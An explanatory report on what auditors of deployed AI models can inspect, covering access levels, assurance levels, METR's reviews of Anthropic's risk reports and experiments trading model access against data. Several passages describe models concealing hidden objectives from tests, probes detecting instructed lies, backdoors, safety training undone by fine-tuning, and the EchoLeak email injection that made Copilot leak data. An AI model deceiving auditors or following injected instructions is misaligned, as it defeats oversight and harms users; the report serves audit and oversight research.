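# Audit access to deployed generative models: what must be open to inspection, and to whom

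## Who uses a deployed model and who audits it

A generative model is a computer program, trained on a large number of examples, that produces text, images or code in response to requests. A developer deploys a model by making it available to other people through a chat window, an office program, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive replies. Most people who rely on a deployed model see only what they type and what the model returns. Someone who wants to check the model or its developer's claims about it may also need stored logs, the text the model wrote while working toward its answer, the numbers it computed, and the developer's own test results.

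An operational user is a person or organisation that uses a deployed model for its own work and sees only what the product shows. An auditor examines the model or its developer's claims and reports whether those claims are accurate. Audit access is the access an auditor receives for that purpose beyond what an operational user has. Inspectability is how far someone who did not build a system can examine its behaviour, internal states and history. It depends on permission, which is of little use if nothing was recorded, and on instrumentation, the equipment that a developer or customer builds into a deployment to record and measure what the model does.

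### The parts of a deployed system

Training produces a model's weights, often billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights stay the same until the developer deploys a new version. While producing an output, the model also computes activations, numbers that differ with every input and normally disappear within moments.

A deployed product contains much besides the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that modern systems rarely consist of a single model, so testing the model gives a limited view of the whole system. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer or the customer, precedes every user's message. Scaffolding, which is ordinary program code, assembles the input and passes the model's output to tools such as search engines, databases or email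 accounts. The developer runs a safety stack of classifiers, filters and monitors around all this, and a log records part of what happened.

Changing any of these parts can change the product's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. In May 2025 someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the case to show why an investigator needs the system prompt as well as the model.

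Many current models also produce text while reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer or action. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that this is plain text like the answer, and that software sorts it into a separate stream. A transcript is the full record of one session, with whatever prompts, reasoning, tool calls and outputs were saved.

### One request through a ministry's drafting assistant

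Suppose a ministry gives its officials an assistant that drafts letters. The ministry's own technicians built it on a developer's hosted model, instructed it in the system prompt to give a legal basis for each decision, and connected it to a database of statutes and past rulings. The assistant mostly works well, but it occasionally cites a court ruling that does not exist.

Suppose an official asks the model for a letter refusing a subsidy. The scaffolding searches the store, selects a few passages and combines them with the system prompt and the official's request. This combined text, the context window, is everything the model has to work from. The official sees only their own request in it. The ministry's administrator can see all the parts, and can also see the combined text if the ministry's software logs it.

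The text then travels to the developer's servers, where filters may screen it and the model processes it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the traces of an AI system by how quickly they vanish. Activations and other working memory on the processing chips come first because the next request may overwrite them. The paper calls recovering them "largely aspirational" with current tools. In practice, somebody must have installed the recording equipment before the incident. The assembled context comes second because it usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logs it.

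Next the model writes its chain of thought, and the administrator can see much less of this step. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. A customer can ask for a summary written by a different model, but newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 send an empty field by default. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software passes back in later turns so that the model can continue. The ministry may therefore have the complete reasoning behind a bad letter on its own servers but be unable to read it.

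OpenAI's practice is similar. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which describes GPT-5.5, customers receive summaries only if they request them, and some must first have OpenAI verify their organisation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives the reason briefly as "for safety". The restriction is a choice about hosted products, not a technical necessity. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that run the model to return the raw text by default. A ministry that ran gpt-oss on its own machines could read everything the model wrote.

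Finally the model's draft passes any remaining filters and reaches the official's screen.

| What the request produces or uses | The official | The ministry's administrator | The developer | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and finished letter | Sees both | Sees both if the ministry logs them | Receives both | Copies, for as long as contracts and settings allow |
| System prompt and retrieved passages | Usually sees neither | Sees both | Receives them inside the assembled text | The exact assembly only if someone logged it |
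| Chain of thought | Sees a summary at most | Sees a summary at most, and may hold an encrypted copy | Can read the raw text | Depends on the developer's storage rules |
| Tool calls | Sees what the product displays | Sees them if logging is on | Receives the calls and results that pass through the model | Depends on logging |
| Activations | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Can record them with instrumentation already running | Almost never anything |
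| Weights | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Holds them | The developer's stored copy of that version |

The administrator's column applies if the ministry assembled the assistant itself. A ministry that bought a finished product would see only what the vendor's control panel shows.

Records of use also disappear over time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. Such a contract protects the subsidy applicants named in the letters, but it also means that an auditor who visits the developer's office a month later may find no record of the session.

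### What the ministry can find out alone

Any official can check whether a cited ruling exists by looking it up. The ministry can also, without anyone's permission, check two hundred letters, count the invented rulings, change the request to forbid case citations, and count again. This gives it an error rate for its own letters, which no developer's general test would provide.

The administrator can narrow down the cause. If the false ruling is in the retrieved passages, the error came from the ministry's document store. If it is nowhere in the assembled text, the model invented it, and the administrator can test whether the system prompt's instruction to give a legal basis makes such inventions more likely.

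Other questions cannot be answered without audit access. If invented rulings became more common in March, did the developer change the model that month? Did the chain of thought mention that no suitable ruling had turned up? Did the developer measure this failure before release, on what kind of task, and did it leave an unflattering result out of its published report? Have other customers reported the same problem? Do the model's activations look different when it invents a ruling than when it recalls a real one? The activations from the original letter are gone, so someone with access to the model's internals would have to run the request again on the same version and record them. Answering the questions about tests and customers requires access to documents and staff more than access to the model.

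Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Using its logs, the firm can show with medium confidence that its document store alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The developer, who has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. An outside regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and then learns that the developer has since updated the model. The confidence grades are illustrative rather than measured, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that their procedure has yet to be tested on a body of real investigations. Their reasoning is still sound, because someone who has only the outputs cannot distinguish between two causes that produce the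 same ones.

### Audit, evaluation, monitoring and investigation

People use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but each activity needs different access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether one specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

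In an evaluation of the drafting assistant, evaluators would give it five hundred legal drafting tasks and count the rulings it invented. Verification would test a developer's claim that its latest version invents half as many. An audit could include both, and auditors would also ask whether the version tested was the one on sale, who chose the tasks, and what happened to bad results.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, made after a system goes into at least partial operation. They sort it by target into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A weekly count of false citations would be functionality monitoring, while a check on whether officials have stopped looking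 citations up would fall under human factors. The developer is poorly placed to make that second check. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and one recurring complaint was that each party in the chain from developer to customer holds only part of the information.

An incident investigation starts from a particular harm, such as a false ruling that has reached a court in the ministry's name. The investigator has to reconstruct the session that produced it, in a form that will stand up to challenge. An average error rate is little help with this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) covers security incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools with little supervision. It calls for keeping the reasoning text for such investigations and warns that context an attacker has manipulated may exist only briefly.

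Researchers disagree about when in a system's life auditing belongs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place it before deployment, while Brundage and colleagues and Vadlamani and colleagues extend it across the whole life. The broader view suits deployed models better, because developers keep changing models, prompts and filters after release, so a finding can become outdated within weeks.

### Auditors, and two senses of "cleared"

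The people who audit deployed models have very unequal access to them. In the survey by Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's internal teams have the fullest technical access. Outside firms that the developer trusts get part of that access under controlled conditions, and government agencies get more than these firms but less than the internal teams. Academic researchers and civil society groups mostly send prompts and study the replies, as any customer could. Users report failures from daily work, including some that no controlled test would have produced.

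Writers on the subject often say that sensitive access should go to "cleared" researchers, which can mean either security-cleared or vetted. A security-cleared researcher is one whom a government has authorised to see classified information. A researcher would need this clearance to read the logs of a model that the Pentagon runs on a classified network. A vetted researcher is one whom a developer or regulator has approved for restricted access. OpenAI, for example, certified the person who wrote the blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* as a "cyber researcher". That certification does not give access to state secrets, nor does a security clearance by itself entitle anyone to a company's weights. A person can hold both, and anyone proposing "cleared" auditors needs to specify which kind they mean.

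### Why users and auditors need different channels

Broad use depends on a channel that is simple, private and stable. An official who wants a letter from the assistant has no use for the reasoning behind it, which according to OpenAI can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words). Officials will not enter an applicant's circumstances if strangers may read them, and they need the assistant to work much the same from one day to the next. An auditor, by contrast, needs detail and stored records, and must sometimes intrude, for example by reading other people's sessions or testing a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

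If everyone had the auditor's access, the applicants' details would become public, competitors would learn the developer's trade secrets, and attackers would see how the filters work. Without any such access, though, outsiders would have to take the developer's word for its claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models for a living, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but some cases support it. In 2025 outside researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices describe what happened but not how or why the assistant complied, so an outsider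 without logs, reasoning traces and a record of the changes cannot judge how good the repair is.

Models with downloadable weights weaken the case for secrecy about weights and reasoning, since anyone can inspect their internals. But a copy of gpt-oss contains no record of what other people typed into the model, how a particular customer set it up, or what its developer found in internal tests and chose not to publish. Somebody still has to decide who may see those records, how much they may see, and on what conditions.

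## Levels of access to a model and to its developer's records

Software testers call a program a black box when they can run it but cannot read its code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, carried this vocabulary over to AI models and made the argument from which most later writers start: an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies cannot examine a model rigorously. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked almost entirely that way. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

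- Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings, such as some of its activations or the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- White-box access covers the full system, including weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
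- Outside-the-box access gives information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

### What an auditor can do with each

An auditor who can only send prompts can run a fixed set of test questions, try by hand to provoke a failure, or have a program search for wordings that do. These methods can prove that a fault exists but not that one is absent, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. The auditor also can't take the system apart to see, for example, whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well while leaving the underlying fault in place.

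A developer can widen black-box access considerably without exposing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts several extensions as black-box access: copies of the model saved at different stages of training (checkpoints), the raw chain of thought, the option to turn filters off, and a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. With these, an auditor can tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI models with the cyberattack filters disabled to measure their underlying ability. OpenAI later listed that test among several incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during outside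 evaluations.

Log-probabilities are the most common grey-box signal. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The log-probability is the logarithm of *p*ᵢ, and the log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the assistant would cite a particular fictitious ruling at a certain point in a letter once in a thousand tries. An auditor who can only sample needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the citation at least once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An auditor with log-probabilities can supply the letter with the citation already included and get its probability in a single run. That probability applies only to the exact preceding text, including any chain of thought, so the auditor still needs to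 do some sampling.

If the auditor can also read activations, they can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a chosen property in those numbers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. Black-box testing can collect conversations and look for flattery in them. But if no classifier can tell from the model's internal states whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. (It is still only as strong as the classifiers they tried.)

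White-box access lets the auditor intervene in the model as well as inspect it. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if each number in the input or the model changed slightly, so an attack program can use them to find failures that a black-box search would have to guess at. The auditor can also steer the model by altering its activations while it runs, which can expose a failure that no tested prompt had triggered. Fine-tuning reveals abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

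An auditor can learn from documents why the developer trained the model as it did and what the developer's own tests found, which none of these techniques reveals. If a developer hired an unrepresentative group to produce training examples, an auditor who knows this has reason to look for particular biases. Researchers who searched widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. The developer's files also save time on purely technical work, because finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months.

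Outside-the-box access should not be ranked on the same scale as black-box, grey-box and white-box access. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, an auditor with unrestricted access to the weights still cannot assess the developer's methods or data. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) nevertheless ranks outside-the-box access between black-box and grey-box access.

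Developers have resisted the idea that auditors need to look inside a model. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and has since also argued for white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box testing, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests examine the actual system and its behaviour, do not depend on how the model works inside, and expose the developer to less risk.

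These positions are compatible because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a certain ability or to bound a specified bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective, since a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They add that current methods for reading a model's internals are not mature enough to settle that question on their own.

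### Time and information as parts of access

The label "white-box" can overstate how useful an auditor's access is, for example when the auditor receives the model's weights only a few days before the report is due. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe access along three dimensions: the model, information about it, and time.

One scheme divides information into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, and grades access to each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, minimal access gives the auditor little more than an assurance about the results. For example, OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial access adds a description of the methods, with sample sizes and margins of error. With comprehensive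 access, the auditor reads the full internal reports and transcripts, and can check whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Evaluators with so little time rely on existing tests and cannot easily repair a failed run or build a new test for the model. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators examined.

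Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into Access Levels. AL1 provides black-box access in the wide sense described above, minimal information and at least 20 business days, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model samples its words, the filters' responses, and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. It might suit the release of a significantly more capable model. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, complete internal reports and more than 20 days, for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

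The Code calls for "appropriate" access and allows three standards for it. Charnock and colleagues match "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" processes to AL3. This is their own reading, and they concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that they knew only what companies had made public. The names of the levels are also only loosely accurate. AL1 is labelled minimal information, but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which they grade as substantial information. It is included because, under the Code, evaluators are expected to judge whether such safeguards work. An evaluator who is told only "AL1" or "grey-box" should still ask for the itemised list.

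More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. Log-probabilities can save time because auditors need fewer samples to reach a firm estimate. But black-box testing may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even if the auditor has the complete training data. Similarly, an auditor with only three days can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation.

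### Four levels of assurance about a company

Charnock and colleagues grade the access an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence a sceptical reader can place in an audit's conclusion. That confidence depends on access and on the auditor's methods, time and independence. The AALs apply to the whole company because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. A developer may run dozens of models and customised versions, and a favourable finding about its main chatbot may not apply to an internal model with wider permissions.

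| Level and duration | Access, added to that of the level before | What the audit can detect | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with chain of thought, logits and switchable filters; some documents and signed statements | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
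| AAL-2, months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
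| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at most a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, very loosely, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and AAL-4 infeasible, and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-4 would be meant to satisfy parties who assume that the company is cheating, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty, and its auditors might need security clearances.

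Their list of records that a company might open runs to about forty entries, and an auditor could use several of them to answer the ministry's questions about its invented rulings. The history of model versions and the system logs would show whether the developer changed the model in March. Results and test sets from internal evaluations would show whether anyone had measured the fault, and a file of user complaints would show whether other customers had reported it. The list also includes records of how the company is run, such as board minutes, approval emails, requests staff passed up to their superiors, and signed statements by management. Auditors might also sit in on meetings and interview employees, from the people who run a process up to board members. Interviews matter because a written release procedure does not show whether anyone follows it.

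Practice has changed since January. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which OpenAI admitted four outside organisations in November. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can speak with staff. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. The kinds of evidence resemble those available at AAL-2, but each organisation examines particular questions rather than the company as a whole. The pilot also appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

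One of the four, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This work is new, since Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. But an outsider can have deep access to a model without conducting an audit. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz remarks that the arrangement looks much like contract work.

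### Cases that strain the categories

Writers define grey-box access differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it as access to the deployment records (logs, system prompts, document stores, tool calls) but not to any of the model's internals. The ministry's administrator has grey-box access by that definition, but by Casper and colleagues' definition has black-box access to the model and some outside-the-box information about its deployment. If an auditor's report says only "grey-box", the auditor could have had access to logs or to the model's activations.

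The chain of thought is harder to classify. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the raw text as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues call it a grey-box signal in their glossary but list it beside black-box access in their description of AAL-1. Both classifications are defensible, since the model writes the text but the product does not show it. A summary of the chain of thought is best treated as part of the product's output, and an auditor who relied on one should say so. When a second model writes the summary, as at Anthropic, and the summary does not mention that a court ruling is missing, an auditor cannot tell whether the chain of thought also failed to mention it or the second model left it out. Developers can give auditors the raw text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable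 internal models with the raw chains of thought.

Fine-tuning through an interface also falls between categories. The auditor uploads training examples, the developer's servers adjust the weights, and the auditor then sends prompts to the altered model without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues call this grey-box access if the auditor supplies only the examples, and white-box access if the auditor also sets the loss function, the formula that defines what the training rewards and penalises. For Casper and colleagues, an auditor has "de facto white-box" access if they can run any procedure they like on the model, including reading and changing its internal states, even if they cannot copy the weights. An interface that accepts only examples does not meet that standard, and a developer who screens the examples can limit the audit further by rejecting the harmful ones that would have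 tested the safeguards.

Casper and colleagues' test depends on which experiments are possible, which makes it more useful than asking whether the weights leave the developer's servers. Keeping the weights there does not guarantee their secrecy. Casper and colleagues point out that certain products of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model, whereas a small subset of the weights may reveal little of importance.

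Developers may let an auditor read a document but not copy it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, on monitored company computers, or in "clean rooms", which are sealed-off physical or digital spaces for confidential material. All of this counts as outside-the-box access, a category that does not distinguish documents the auditor can copy from those the auditor can only read. The restriction weakens the audit, because the auditor cannot reread a passage when someone disputes it, and a second auditor may be unable to repeat the check. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. A conclusion that rests on a read-only document is fragile in this sense unless other auditors get the same access.

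Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A full account of access would therefore state separately what the auditor could see, keep and publish.

### Documents and answers: METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an auditor can do with outside-the-box access. In these reports, Anthropic presents evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR checks that argument instead of making its own. METR (2025) had piloted this format the year before, using redacted and unredacted drafts and further evidence provided in writing and in conversation.

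For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it had removed from the public version. It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged each removal by its scope, the reason given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and its relevance to any point of disagreement. METR found that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests without telling the public much about the risk, although some information in one passage could have been published with little harm.

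The removed passages hardly affected METR's conclusions, but the private answers changed several points. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. It downgraded another after learning more about a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had done a basic manual check and found that these looked no worse than the others. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, which had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the report's other experiments.

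METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared in May and covers the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR could still use the March material, and Anthropic added a non-public supplement with an internal review, some results of its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey.

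The survey was the main support for Anthropic's claim. Sixteen employees answered it, and the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which can still be well above "very low". Because METR had the questions, it could also see that staff could read in the survey's title and introduction what the result was for, and that one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

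Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Correspondence showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was fifteen who did not believe the model met the threshold and one missing reply. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR recommends that readers use the original review.

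METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Access to documents had allowed METR to show that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, but METR needed evidence about the model's behaviour to decide whether the conclusion was true.

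METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, and it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the supplementary evidence private. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication. It removed nothing, but it could have vetoed the whole review. METR wants future arrangements to exclude this veto power.

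## How much deeper access improves an audit

Casper and colleagues argued against black-box auditing by listing the techniques it rules out. A regulator cannot learn from that list how much those techniques improve an audit, or whether the auditor could get the same improvement by asking the model more questions. To find out, researchers need to give auditors different kinds of access to a model with a fault they already know about, then compare the results.

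### Varying access, queries and computing power together

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as one of three resources an auditor may run short of. The other two are data (the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has) and compute (the size of the program used to analyse them).

In the experiments, a probe stands in for the auditor. The researchers choose a property to check, such as whether a reply is a lie, and collect many examples for which they know the right answer. For each combination of resources, such as 100 transcripts, the model's outputs only, and 2,000 adjustable parameters, they train a probe and score it on examples it has not seen. Access starts with the output alone, then adds the model's confidence in that output, then its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The hidden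 layers are added in order, from the one nearest the output back towards the input.

The scores form a surface over the three resources, and a level curve joins all the combinations that give the same score. If one curve includes both a combination with much access and little data and one with little access and much data, the auditor can trade access for data without losing quality. Goyal and colleagues call two such resources fungible. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, extra data does not improve the score.

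No auditor could use this method in a real audit, since it requires full access to the model and the right answers in advance. It is meant to inform the people who write access rules. The scores are lower bounds, because a better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources.

### Biased classifiers

The simplest of the three tasks is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

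Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others. They then had probes estimate each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries. Giving the probes access to the classifier's internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10.

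One would expect this, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and an auditor who can see those outputs needs only a large enough sample. If a model approves about half the applicants in each group and the auditor tests *m* applicants per group, the standard error of the estimated gap is about √(0.5/*m*). That is 0.1 with 50 applicants per group and 0.01 with 5,000. The ministry in the earlier example could check its drafting assistant for this kind of bias without asking the developer for anything.

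Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, reached a similar result with a bias that the auditor had to discover. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. In the data for one network, they lowered the recorded risk of women farmers over 65 to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, with a tool for running calculations. In three runs the tool held the network's weights, and in three it returned only its predictions. Astra identified the affected group almost perfectly in all six. On a matching network without the bias, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights.

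Astra did worse when its prompt contained the weights but it had no way to compute with them. Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered and access to the weights did not. They also wrote a short conventional program that found the group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70, and they knew what form the bias took when they wrote it.

Their largest network had 20 inputs and 38,401 weights, and Astra could query it freely. A few thousand well-chosen queries reveal most of the structure of a function that small. A language model accepts any text as input, so the same approach would leave most of its behaviour unexplored.

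### Swapped answers

An auditor who relies on outputs also has to trust that each one is the model's real response to the query. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The probe is used to distinguish honest responses from swapped ones. Its score is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

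Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because the prediction alone contains no information about the input that produced it. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers discard. Using larger probes, or more than about 100 queries per classifier, helped little.

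These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but kept the classifier's confidence about the same. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the classifier was usually unsure about it, and its raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. A more determined developer could also invent the activations, which they did not test. They used 1,500 tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence of what an auditor would gain on a commercial language model. Bare predictions should still fail there, because no amount of data helps if the auditor cannot link an answer to its question.

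### Lies, and the price of a hidden layer

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with downloadable weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies and honest replies published by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2026). In the portion used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

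Averaged over the four models, a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers had an AUROC of 0.90, and one given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer had 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.98. Adding the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 on average. Probe size mattered more with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. There, scores varied by 0.07 to 0.10 between probe sizes, depending on the model, and the smallest probe did visibly worse.

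The averages conceal large differences between the models. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probes. "No hidden layer" means the probe had the text of the reply and a summary of its log-probabilities.

| Model audited | 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
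| Gemma (27 billion) | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama (70 billion) | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen (72 billion) | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Suppose an auditor has 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's hidden layers. If the developer offered more transcripts in place of that access, how many would the auditor need to make up for losing it?

For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts make up for losing the layer, giving a score of 0.856, slightly above the 0.849 that the auditor had before. For Gemma it takes about 3,000, at which point the two scores, 0.932 and 0.930, are practically the same. For Llama even 3,000 transcripts are not enough, giving 0.915 against 0.936. For Qwen the auditor should refuse to give up the layer in exchange for more transcripts, because 3,000 of them give 0.884 against 0.983, and the last 1,200 raised the score by only 0.018.

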